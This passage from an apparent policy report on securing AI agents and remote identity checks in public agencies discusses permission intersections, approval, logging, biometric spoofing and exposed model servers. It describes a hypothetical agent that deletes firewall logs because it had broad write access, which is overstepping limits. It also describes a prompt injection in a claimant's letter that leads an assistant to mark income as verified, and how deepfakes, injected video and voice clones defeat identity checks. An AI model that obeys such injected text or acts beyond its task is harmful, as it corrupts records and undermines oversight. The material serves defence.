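Checking A alone repeats the compiler's mistake. If the assistant can take five kinds of action on all of the agency's 40,000 cases, a caseworker can use it to open files that she could not open herself. Checking U alone prevents this, but lets the assistant do anything that she can do, including changing a claimant's bank details, even if the agency never meant to leave that to software. Checking both still leaves the assistant free to alter one of her cases while it summarises another. A request should therefore pass only if it belongs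 to all three sets:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T,

where E is the effective permission. Since E lies inside each of the three sets, delegating a task to the assistant can never add a right that the caseworker, the assistant or the task lacks.

The table shows the number of permitted combinations of action and case for a caseworker who has 60 cases and can take 12 kinds of action on each, including the five available to the assistant. The task is to summarise one case, so the assistant must read that case's record and documents.

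| Rule | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| Agent's rights only (A) | 200,000 |
| User's rights only (U) | 720 |
| User's and agent's rights (U ∩ A) | 300 |
| User's rights, agent's rights and task (U ∩ A ∩ T) | 2 |

Australia's Information Security Manual requires each tool call by an AI agent to satisfy both the access controls of the user who started it and a separate authorisation for the agent and the task, with permissions limited to the minimum that both allow (ISM-2157). It also restricts an agent to the tools, functions and permissions that its purpose requires (ISM-2156).

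In an example from the joint guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. Checking the user's permissions (U) would prevent this if the insider had no right to delete logs. Checking what the task requires (T) would prevent it even if the insider had that right, because installing a patch does not require deleting logs.

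#### An injected instruction inside the intersection

The rule also protects against the claimant's letter if the caseworker has asked only for a summary. The assistant may still follow the letter and try to mark the income as verified, but the records service refuses because a summary does not need that action. This is safer than passing along only the caseworker's identity.

Now suppose she asks the assistant to compare the declared income with the payslip and mark the income as verified if they match. She is allowed to verify income in this case, the agency lets the assistant do so, and the task requires it, so the letter's instruction falls within all three sets. The records service will accept the verification even if the payslip shows twice the declared income, because the permission covers the action but not the condition that the figures match.

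An injected action will pass the permission check if the assistant is allowed to take that action, and the assistant needs some permissions to do any work. Granting fewer permissions reduces the harm an attacker can cause, but it cannot distinguish a legitimate use of a permission from a malicious one.

The agency could follow the rule about privileges and add a fourth set for the rights of the person who wrote the text. But the assistant has to read the claimant's documents to verify her income, so this would in practice return the task to the caseworker.

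#### Setting the task's scope

The intersection gives little protection if the model chooses T after reading the letter, because the letter could lead it to include permissions the task doesn't need. The software should fix the scope before the model reads the letter, for example when the caseworker presses a button marked "summarise". A typed request such as "sort out this case" is harder to convert into a list of actions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be predictable, but do not answer the question. The benefits agency could offer a fixed menu of tasks, which would be safer but would give up some of the flexibility that people choose agents for.

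When the assistant runs a scheduled task, such as checking new applications for missing documents every night, no user has started it, so U is undefined. The agency could use a separate agent for this work, with permission to read applications and create a list but not to change any record.

### A fresh decision for each request

The joint guidance recommends that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for every request while an agent is running. In its example, an agent that handles customer-support tickets checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use the old authorisation decisions to reach account functions that should need a new check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

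If a manager at the benefits agency reassigned case 20931 at 10:04, the token in the earlier example would stay valid for another three minutes, but a policy decision point that checked current case assignments would refuse the assistant's next request.

Checking permissions on each tool call would probably add little time. At the speed of Arceo and Narsing's access check for document retrieval, a task with 15 tool calls would take about 0.3 seconds longer. Outages are a bigger problem. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorisation company Permit.io, points out that when the policy service fails, an organisation must either halt critical work or let requests through unchecked. The benefits agency could block the assistant's changes during an outage and have caseworkers make urgent ones by hand, as long as the records system can still check the caseworkers'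 permissions.

The decision point should apply written rules, so that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. The joint guidance also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. That might catch some mistakes, but an injected instruction may fool the second agent too.

### Human approval and its limits

An injected instruction can call for actions that an agent is permitted to take, so governments also want a person to approve the most serious ones. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators choose which actions need approval and must not delegate that choice to the agent. If the assistant could choose, a letter that caused it to verify an income might also cause it to classify the verification as routine. The benefits agency should therefore list these actions in its access policy, and the software that runs the tools should hold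 each listed call until a caseworker approves it.

The agencies suggest classifying actions by their impact, their likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. Entering a declared income is easy to undo, so it doesn't need approval. Marking that income as verified should need approval because it can release a payment. Changing a claimant's bank details might be serious enough that the assistant should not be permitted to do it. Australia's control on human approval (ISM-2113) leaves each agency to decide which actions count as sensitive or high-impact.

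#### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks for approval too often can make that approval worthless, because its user learns to click "allow" so that her work can continue. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login prompts until she accepts one.

If 600 caseworkers each approved 40 actions a day, at 20 seconds per approval, the agency would spend 133 hours of staff time a day on 24,000 approvals. If one request in 10,000 came from an injected instruction, each caseworker would see one about every 250 working days, so she would have little reason to expect any given request to be malicious.

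The agency can make approvals fewer and more informative. Ordinary software, not the model, should build the approval screen from the tool call, because a letter that influences the call can also influence the model's explanation of it. For a change to someone's income, the screen could show the old value, the proposed value and the payslip. The caseworker could then check the proposed value against the payslip, but this might take her a minute instead of 20 seconds. If she has to do this for every case, the assistant saves her less time.

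NIST mentions that AI companies are developing "flight plans", in which a person approves a sequence of actions in advance, so the agent interrupts them less often. This works well against a prompt injection that adds a step, but less well against one that changes a value inside an approved step. For example, a caseworker who approves "enter the income from the payslip" has not yet seen the figure, so their approval can't catch an injection that changes it.

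The joint guidance proposes that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both agents and people approve those with high stakes. Agents that use the same model and read the same letter give less protection than independent checks would. Using different models would help somewhat, though CAISI found that attacks on robust models often work on weaker ones too.

An attacker could also request a user's password through elicitation, an MCP function that lets a tool ask the user for further input. NIST notes that the protocol warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a caseworker who is used to answering the assistant's questions may not notice when one goes against this advice. If she signed in with a phishing-resistant security key, she would have no reusable code to type in.

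### Logs that name the user and the agent

When someone discovers a false record, investigators have to work out who or what changed it. What they find depends on how the assistant connected to the records service. This table shows what each arrangement would record after the claimant's letter led the assistant to verify her income.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant verified the income | The caseworker |
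| Caseworker's own credentials | Caseworker 417 verified the income | The assistant |
| Delegation token | The assistant, acting for caseworker 417, verified the income | The letter |
| Delegation token and a record of the model's input | The same entry, with the letter among the documents the model had read | Proof that the letter caused the action |

The second arrangement could lead the agency to discipline a caseworker for something she did not do or see. A delegation token makes this less likely, but an investigator also needs the list of documents to find the attack, and may have to run the same input through the model again. The model may respond differently the second time, so one failure to reproduce the attack does not show that the letter was harmless.

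Australia requires central logs of an agentic application's tool calls, external requests and outputs, in enough detail for an investigation (ISM-2159). The control does not explicitly mention the content the model read, but the joint guidance recommends recording what information an agent retrieved. It also recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agencies acknowledge that complete logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes important entries harder to find.

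The guidance also recommends mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", so that an agent or its owner cannot later deny having sent a request. This overstates what TLS can do. Both sides of a connection hold the keys that protect its messages, so a saved message does not prove to an outsider which side wrote it. The guidance also recommends signing commands, which does produce lasting evidence. A signature would show that the assistant's key authorised the change, but not that the caseworker wanted it.

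Attribution becomes harder when agents create other agents. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that SP 800-53 assumes organisations can attribute actions to specific actors. If the benefits assistant started a temporary agent for each of ten attachments and they all used the assistant's key, the log would attribute all their actions to one actor. The joint guidance would forbid agents to delegate without approval unless each delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

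### NIST's project and the dispute over standards

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for AI agents. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products. The candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and MCP. Booth and colleagues also ask how to identify agents, manage their keys, delegate authority to them, keep tamper-proof logs and limit the damage from prompt injection.

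Comments closed on 2 April. There were over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Drawing on those comments, NIST argued in its August post that agents were bringing back old mistakes: shared credentials, permanent keys, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval. It recommended building on existing standards. Harold Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE wrote a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets, which include giving agents their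 own identities and minimal, temporary access, and keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. Stopping a confused deputy requires combining the tenets on delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Respondents and readers disagree about how large the gap is. Pindrop, a voice-security company, strongly supports applying the existing standards but wants to extend them beyond static credentials. SpruceID argues that those standards do not fully handle chains of delegation or permissions that travel between organisations. It proposes signed credentials that an agent could carry between organisations, and asks the NCCoE to test them against ordinary OAuth delegation. Both companies sell identity technology, so a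 direct comparison by NIST would be more useful than their claims.

The objection about chains has a sound technical basis. Suppose the benefits assistant passes work to a translation agent at another organisation, which passes part of it to a third agent. A token from the exchange standard can list all three as actors, but under the standard, services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The list therefore does not prove that each agent passed on fewer rights than it received. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry the original limits through the chain.

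Software that supports the standards is also less mature than their texts suggest. In response to a separate NIST request on agent security, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, said that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems whose use and deployment are still maturing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios. The benefits assistant is a simple scenario because it works inside one agency for one caseworker at a time. Its engineers can build the token and the intersection rule with existing standards, but they will have to define the tasks themselves.

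One reader who commented on NIST's August post made the more basic objection that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The income check example supports this, because a better token format would not reveal that the payslip and the declared income disagree. Faster work on identity standards would help with stolen keys, excessive access and unclear logs, but the agency would still need someone to check the facts behind a permitted action.

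Claimants may also start to use their own agents. If a claimant gives an agent her password, it can complete the application form for her, and the agency may be unable to tell the two apart. NIST considers such consumer cases harder because an organisation has little or no control over the agent's identity. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for security keys, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users. Booth and colleagues did not include outside agents from untrusted sources in the project's first phase, so the project will not yet help the agency establish whether an application comes from the claimant, her agent or someone impersonating her.

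## When the AI system is itself the identity check

Before it pays a claim, the benefits agency has to establish that the applicant is the person named on the form. Many public services do this remotely, with models that examine a photographed document and a selfie. An attacker who fools these models has bypassed authentication, and every later access check will treat him as the person he impersonated. A face check produces a score, so someone has to decide how high a score is enough, whereas the signature from a caseworker's security key is either valid or invalid.

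### From document to decision

A remote check usually has five steps:

1. Document capture. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence with her phone. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with any barcode or machine-readable strip.
2. Selfie. She takes a photograph or short video of her face.
3. Face comparison. A model converts the selfie and the portrait on the document into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are.
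4. Liveness test. Another model judges whether the camera saw a living person or a fake, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. An active test asks her to do something, like turning her head. A passive test analyses the images without asking for anything.
5. Decision. The software compares each score with a threshold. If the threshold for the face comparison is 0.80, a score of 0.83 passes. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would turn away more impostors, but also more genuine applicants whose licence photograph is ten years old.

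Some services compare the selfie with a photograph the government already holds, so a forged portrait is no use. Australia plans to do this for one level of myID, its national digital identity, according to Biometric Update's *Australia plans biometric liveness detection refresh for national digital ID*.

### Three error rates

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between a person and their own portrait that it wrongly rejects. A separate rate measures how often the system accepts a deliberate fake of the right person's face.

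NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, a chapter of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), sets a limit for each rate. Suppose 200,000 genuine people apply to the benefits agency in a year, along with 2,000 fraudsters. Of the fraudsters, 1,000 use stolen documents and their own undisguised faces, and 1,000 show the camera a fake of the victim's face. Everyone tries once, and the system only just meets NIST's limits.

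| Error | NIST's limit | Cases in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's own face matches the victim's document | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1, or one every ten years |
| The comparison rejects a genuine applicant | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| The system accepts a fake of the victim's face | Below 7% | Up to 70 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false match rate of one in 10,000 and still sell a system that accepts fakes 700 times as often. A good photograph of the victim shows the victim's face, so even a perfect comparison model should match it. Improving the false match rate tenfold would cut the first row to one case a century, but the 70 fakes would still be accepted because only the liveness test can reduce that number.

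Repeated attempts raise a fraudster's chance of success, as they do with prompt injection. If each attempt has a 7% chance of succeeding, ten independent attempts have a 52% chance of at least one success, so the agency should limit the number of attempts for each identity.

The first row is also optimistic, because a fraudster can choose a victim who resembles him. In 2025 tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the median system's false match rate rose 11-fold when impostors were demographically similar to their victims, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. At that higher rate, the benefits agency would have about one false match a year.

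A forged document avoids all three limits. The fraudster puts his own portrait beside the victim's name, then uses his real face to pass the liveness test and the comparison. The New Jersey man who wore wigs to verify fake driving licences did something similar. NIST lets document checks accept up to 10% of forgeries. Reading the chip in a modern passport gives much better protection, because the issuing government has signed the data on it, including the portrait.

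### Fakes shown to the camera and video that bypasses it

A presentation attack shows a fake to a real camera. A video injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, replaces the camera's signal with forged video. Fraudsters can use a deepfake, a computer-generated imitation of a person, in either attack, by playing it on a screen in front of the phone or injecting it directly.

A liveness test may look for the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen, but injected video contains neither. NIST says that liveness tests still make injection harder, because the forged video has to pass them, but that they are not sufficient. Revision 4 of its guidelines added controls for injection and forged media.

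| Control | Against a fake shown to the camera | Against injected video |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness test | The main defence | Some help |
| Detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones | None, because the camera is real | Stops common methods |
| Device attestation | None | Makes it harder to alter the phone or the app |
| Authenticated, encrypted channel | None | Stops outsiders from changing the video, but not the applicant |
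| Analysing images for signs of forgery | Helps if the fake is a deepfake | Helps if the forgery leaves traces |
| Random requests, such as moving a hand across the face | Stops photographs and most recordings | Stops video prepared in advance, but not always a live deepfake |

Encrypting the channel does little against injection because the attacker controls the phone at one end. The forged video enters the channel in the normal way and arrives intact. Software that looks for virtual cameras is limited for the same reason, since it runs on the attacker's device and the attacker can try to hide the cameras from it. Device attestation is harder to evade because a key in the phone's hardware signs a statement about the software that is running. However, it excludes applicants with old phones or borrowed computers, who need another way to apply.

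NIST requires providers to look for signs of a false camera, analyse all submitted media for forgery and use authenticated, protected channels. It recommends attestation or camera authentication, but does not require either. It requires random requests when a member of staff conducts the check by video, but not when software does it alone.

#### What the test standards cover

NIST requires tests of face comparison to follow ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-10, the second of which covers differences between demographic groups. Tests of presentation attacks must follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. That standard describes how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so a supplier's claim to have completed an ISO test means little without the results. An average can also hide a weakness. If the testers used mostly photographs, a system that stops every photograph but accepts half of all masks would still score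 well.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection attacks. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, for evaluating how well systems detect injected biometric data. NIST's requirements do not refer to it. Under those requirements, providers must test their image analysis on available forgeries and give agencies the false-negative rates on request, but NIST sets no maximum rate. A system can therefore meet the 7% limit on presentation attacks and still miss most injected videos.

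The Australian Taxation Office, which runs myID, asked suppliers in 2026 for a false match rate of 0.01% or lower, the same as NIST's, but accepted a false non-match rate of up to 3%. At the benefits agency, that would mean 6,000 wrongly rejected applicants instead of 2,000. The office also wants suppliers to disclose any limitations or exclusions in their test reports, according to Biometric Update's *Liveness detection tender from Australian Tax Office updated with new info*. An agency needs this information to know, for example, whether a laboratory left masks out of its tests.

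### What independent tests found

DHS tested commercial systems at its Maryland facility in an earlier demonstration and again in the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. For the rally, it set minimum thresholds and stricter goals for each type of system. The table shows how many systems met at least the minimum security threshold.

| Part of the check | Systems tested | Systems with acceptable security |
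|---|---|---|
| Face comparison, against demographically similar impostors | 16 | 7 |
| Document checks | 7 | 2 |
| Active liveness tests | 6 | 3 |
| Passive liveness tests | 12 | 1 |

Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the face-comparison track tested 16 systems using 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones. Ten systems met all the main thresholds, but three rejected more than half of the genuine matches.

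Document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a system that rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries. Another system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. The document check is therefore a likely way in for a fraudster, even if the agency's face comparison is excellent.

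The best liveness tests work well. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that Paravision's passive system took 2.3 seconds, accepted 1.7% of fakes and refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Idemia's active system took 23 seconds, accepted 3.3% of fakes and refused 4.8% of genuine users. A third system stopped every fake but refused about 6% of genuine users, which would be 12,000 people a year at the benefits agency.

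These figures are for presentation attacks, so they do not show how the systems would handle injected video. They also measure the liveness test alone, whereas NIST's 7% counts only fakes that get through the whole check. DHS anonymised the results, and the suppliers that have identified themselves are mostly those that did well. An agency can ask any supplier that took part which results were its own.

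Few agencies could repeat such tests. SAIC (2026), a contractor whose staff work on the Maryland tests, says that realistic data kept secret from suppliers is scarce and that large trials are expensive. SAIC has an interest in selling its testing expertise, but most benefits agencies could not recruit more than 1,600 volunteers.

#### Differences between groups

Under NIST's guidelines, error rates for any demographic group may be at most 25% higher than for the whole population. If the comparison rejects 0.6% of genuine users overall, it may reject no more than 0.75% of those in any one group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and must use the same threshold for everyone.

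Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the more effective face-comparison systems in the earlier DHS demonstration performed consistently across demographic groups. Liveness checks were a bigger problem, especially for older people. DHS tested 21 liveness systems with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the active systems wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. If NIST's 25% rule applied to those refusals, the 20% rate would break it unless people over 45 made up at least 64% of users.

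It is unclear whether the rule applies, because NIST's examples concern only false matches and false non-matches. NIST's 1% limit on wrongly rejecting genuine users also covers only the face comparison. The median active system in the demonstration refused 15% of genuine users, which would be 30,000 people at the benefits agency, and NIST sets no maximum for these refusals. The median passive system refused none, though the worst refused 38%. An agency should write its own limit into the contract and measure the refusal rate separately for older applicants.

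Results also varied with the type of smartphone. NIST requires providers to test on devices like those their users have. This matters for a benefits agency because many of its applicants may have old or cheap phones.

### Australia's voiceprint

Voice checks are open to the same attacks. Centrelink, Australia's welfare payment service, and the Australian Taxation Office let callers prove their identity with a voiceprint, a recording of how they speak. By March 2020, more than 1.2 million people had enrolled a voiceprint with Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. By the end of February 2023, 3.8 million Centrelink customers and over 7.1 million tax office customers had used the voice checks, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*.

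In March 2023 a Guardian Australia journalist used an AI clone of his voice to get into his own Centrelink account. He also needed his customer reference number, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. He trained the clone on four minutes of speech but did not disclose how many attempts he made, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. The test shows that the attack was possible, but it involved only one person and one account, so it cannot establish how often the attack would work. Nuance, which supplied the system, pointed to a claim of 86% to 99% accuracy in detecting synthetic voices.

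Both agencies have kept the system. The tax office was still enrolling voiceprints when it published its *Privacy notice* (2026) in January. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated on 9 November 2026, still tells callers to enter a customer number and say "In Australia, my voice identifies me". Every caller says the same published sentence, so an attacker knows what a cloned voice must say. Services Australia says the system can detect impersonation and recordings, but gives no test results for cloned voices. It may have improved its detection since 2023, but callers have no way to check.

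Enrolling a voiceprint with the tax office is optional. Callers without one have to answer questions every time, and someone who has stolen enough personal information could answer them too. Customers can delete a voiceprint and record a new one, but unlike a stolen password, a cloned voice remains useful to an attacker after the change because the customer still sounds the same.

### People whom the check wrongly refuses

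NIST requires identity providers to offer redress that is easy to find and use. It also recommends trusted referees, who are trained staff who can verify an applicant when an automated check fails or the applicant lacks the usual documents. A referee can meet the applicant in person or by video. The provider may also let someone who knows the applicant vouch for them, after verifying that person's identity. A code sent to a confirmed postal address or phone can replace a face comparison at NIST's two lower levels of assurance.

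These routes take time. If the benefits agency's liveness test refuses 5% of its 200,000 genuine applicants and the face comparison refuses 1% of the rest, 11,900 people are refused. If half of them succeed on a second attempt, 5,950 need an appointment. At half an hour each, the appointments take about 3,000 hours of staff time. If each claimant waits ten days, their payments are delayed by almost 60,000 days in total. They also pay bus fares and may lose a morning's wages. Older people would make up a disproportionate share of these claimants if the pattern in the DHS demonstration held.

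A provider may also compare each new face with everyone already enrolled, to catch people claiming under two names. NIST allows a wrong match in one search out of 1,000, which would be up to 200 people a year at this agency. It forbids providers from refusing anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it, since the two faces may belong to twins.

The agency has to secure the fallback too, because a fraudster can fail the face check on purpose to reach an easier one. Referees need training in comparing faces and spotting false documents, and NIST requires providers to reassess them every year. If a referee sees someone who has failed an automated fraud check, the provider must give the referee a summary of the failure. A video appointment is still open to injected video. Meeting in person removes that risk and lets staff look for a mask, though they can still miss a convincing forged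 document or accept a bribe.

A failed face check is also weak evidence of fraud. In this example, 11,900 genuine people fail on their first attempt, compared with fewer than 2,000 fraudsters. If the agency used these failures as a warning sign in its fraud classifier, it could refer an elderly claimant to an investigator because she held her phone badly.

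## What agencies and operators do in practice

A benefits agency can include every control described so far in its security plan and still leave its model server open to the internet. Public evidence of what agencies do comes mostly from American auditors, who read documents and interview officials but rarely test a model by attacking it. The British and Australian national audit offices appear not to have published any audit of how well agencies protect AI from manipulation. Internet scans cover far more systems than audits do, but they seldom reveal who owns them.

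### Missing approvals at the Department of Agriculture

Most US departments have an Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog that also reports to Congress. The most direct evidence on AI security comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). Of the 82 AI use cases that USDA had listed as in operation, 73 (89%) had gone live without an authorisation to operate. Of the nine that had authorisation, two lacked required documents in the department's tracking system.

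A 2014 USDA regulation already required an authorisation for every IT system, including cloud services that contractors provide, so these systems needed approval even without a new AI rule. The inspectors blamed the department's process for introducing AI, which put adoption ahead of security.

A use case is one purpose that AI serves. Several can run on one system, so the 73 use cases may represent fewer than 73 unapproved systems. The inspectors also could not verify that the list was complete. USDA compiles it each year by asking the people responsible for each use case to describe it, so an AI tool that staff used without telling anyone would not appear.

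The inspectors also picked eight use cases whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Under the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, USDA had to decide whether each was "high-impact", but it had not carried out or documented the reviews. The inspectors chose the eight by judgement, so the result cannot be generalised to the other 74. Officials also said they had not written or updated any policies to cover AI, although the deadline was 29 December 2025.

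USDA agreed with all four of the inspectors' recommendations. It plans to have a process in place by the end of 2026 for reviewing existing authorisations when somebody adds AI to an approved system. At the benefits agency, such a process should flag the change that connected the assistant to the records database.

The inspectors compared security controls with departmental rules, but they do not report trying to fool a classifier or hide instructions in a document. An unapproved use case might resist such attacks better than an approved one, but managers have no assurance that anyone checked the 73 that lack approval.

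### Clinical notes that nobody can trace

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that may handle patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers work between October 2025 and February 2026. Inspectors found that staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal library, 79 of them clinical. The most common clinical uses were drafting notes and summarising a patient's care.

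VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool for writing clinical notes, as high-impact, so it had to test the tool before deployment and provide human oversight. It had not classified the two chat tools that way, even though staff used them for similar work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The department had classified products by their intended purpose, but the risk depended on how people used them.

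VA also had no way to label or trace notes that AI had written. VA OIG warns that without one, the department cannot readily detect patterns of error or investigate safety events. The review concerned accidental errors, but the same gap would hamper an investigation of an attack. For example, a hidden instruction in a referral letter could make a chat tool leave an allergy out of a summary, and a doctor could then paste that summary into the patient's record. An investigator who later found the error could not tell from the record that a model had written the text.

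Neither chat tool could search the web during the review. VA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat, which gives text written by strangers a new way to reach the model. The inspectors do not discuss this risk. They recommended that VA evaluate the chat tools as high-impact, and the department agreed.

### Weak foundations across the federal government

An agency needs to know which model servers it runs before it can patch them. The AI use cases reported by 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Some of that increase may come from better reporting. But Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's work on cyber security, says in GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* that many agencies still lack a full understanding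 of what AI they have.

AI systems also depend on the security of the networks around them. By law, each agency must have its whole security programme reviewed every year:

- USDA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Federal Information Security Modernization Act* put USDA's programme at maturity level 3, which is ineffective by the budget office's criteria.
- The Department of Health and Human Services received a rating of "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG. Its auditors examined systems from five divisions.
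- VA still has significant difficulty complying with the law, according to an audit for fiscal year 2025 that VA OIG (2026) commissioned from an outside firm.

These ratings cover entire departments, so they cannot establish how well any one model is protected.

Several GAO findings concern the access controls that AI agents depend on. GAO's *Information Security*, a web page that tracks its recommendations, lists 40 from a November 2026 report on zero-trust architecture. One is for USDA to plan how it will fully identify the actors in its IT environment. Under NIST's account of zero trust, these actors include service accounts as well as people, so a department that has not identified them cannot confirm that each AI agent has its own account. All 40 remain open, but GAO issued them only recently. In an earlier review, officials from 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they had not fully implemented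 the network-security and data-protection functions of a federal monitoring programme.

Many agencies rent AI as a cloud service. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that some agencies did not fully monitor their cloud security controls, and some had not documented how they would respond to or recover from an incident. GAO reviewed only eight cloud systems, two at each of four agencies it selected by their number of cloud authorisations. It chose the systems to represent a range of services, not because they ran AI.

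Agencies may also struggle to judge what suppliers offer them. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some officials reported difficulty getting technical experts to help evaluate contractors' proposals. GAO reviewed 13 purchases and found that agencies were not systematically recording what they learned. This makes it harder to reuse effective contract terms or improve testing, as Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* points out. For example, if one agency negotiates advance notice of every model update, another might not know to ask for it.

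Experts convened by GAO for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that using AI may reveal sensitive information in raw data. They named ten challenges in protecting privacy, and the budget office's guidance did not fully address eight of them, according to HSToday's *GAO*. The review did not test whether outsiders could extract the data.

A survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders by Market Connections and GovExec suggests that officials are aware of the gaps in access control. Route Fifty's summary, *From Policy to Practice*, reports that nearly all of them agreed agencies should govern AI like any other identity in a zero-trust system, but only 11%, or about 30 people, had fully integrated it. It also reports that 24% had real visibility into the AI traffic between programs, and 13% enforced security policy consistently across agents, applications, devices and cloud services. The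 summary promotes a downloadable report, and respondents were assessing their own organisations. Several may work for the same agency, so the percentages don't measure the share of agencies.

### Model servers open to anyone

Internet scans cover model servers in general, including those of companies, universities and hobbyists. Many look for Ollama, free software for running language models on one's own computers. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach an Ollama server, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. An engineer at the benefits agency might change the setting for an afternoon's testing and forget to change it back.

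SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected computers, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. Other counts differ widely. Cisco Talos found 1,139 in September 2025 by searching Shodan, an index of devices on the internet. The same search returned over 25,000 in April 2026, according to insecurestack's blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*. The security company Cyera put the number above 300,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

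| Servers found | Source of the count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,139 | Cisco Talos, September 2025 | One search of Shodan |
| Over 25,000 | insecurestack, April 2026 | The same search, after Shodan had probably improved its indexing |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS and Censys | Every server seen at least once in 293 days |
| Over 300,000 | Cyera, reported in May 2026 | An estimate of servers at risk from one software flaw |

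Some of the difference comes from counting methods. In the SentinelLABS scans, 36% of the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and produced 76% of all sightings. A search on a single day would find most of the frequently seen servers and few of those seen once. The figures of 25,000 and 175,108 may therefore describe similar populations. The 22-fold growth between the two Shodan searches is also uncertain. The blogger accepts that better indexing explains part of it, but doubts it explains all.

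Anyone who finds a server without a login can use its computing power for free. If the owner has connected it to internal documents, a stranger can also ask for a summary of them. Limits on each user's queries have no effect because the server has no user accounts to count queries against.

SentinelLABS considers servers with tools the most serious risk, and over 48% of the servers it found advertised tool calling. This figure probably overstates the danger, because the label means only that a model can request a tool, and someone still has to connect one. The scan did not establish how many servers could change a file or a record.

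The scans also do not show how many of the servers belong to government. SentinelLABS sorted the servers by type of network, such as home broadband or large cloud providers, and could not classify between 16% and 19% of them. An agency can get a better count of its own servers by scanning its internet addresses and asking its cloud provider for a list of running services.

#### A flaw in the software that loads models

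Requiring a login is especially important when the serving software has a flaw. In May 2026 ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, relayed Cyera's warning about a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482. Ollama reads models from GGUF files, which record the position and size of each block of numbers. Without logging in, an attacker can send a file that gives false sizes. Ollama then reads past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory, which may contain sensitive information.

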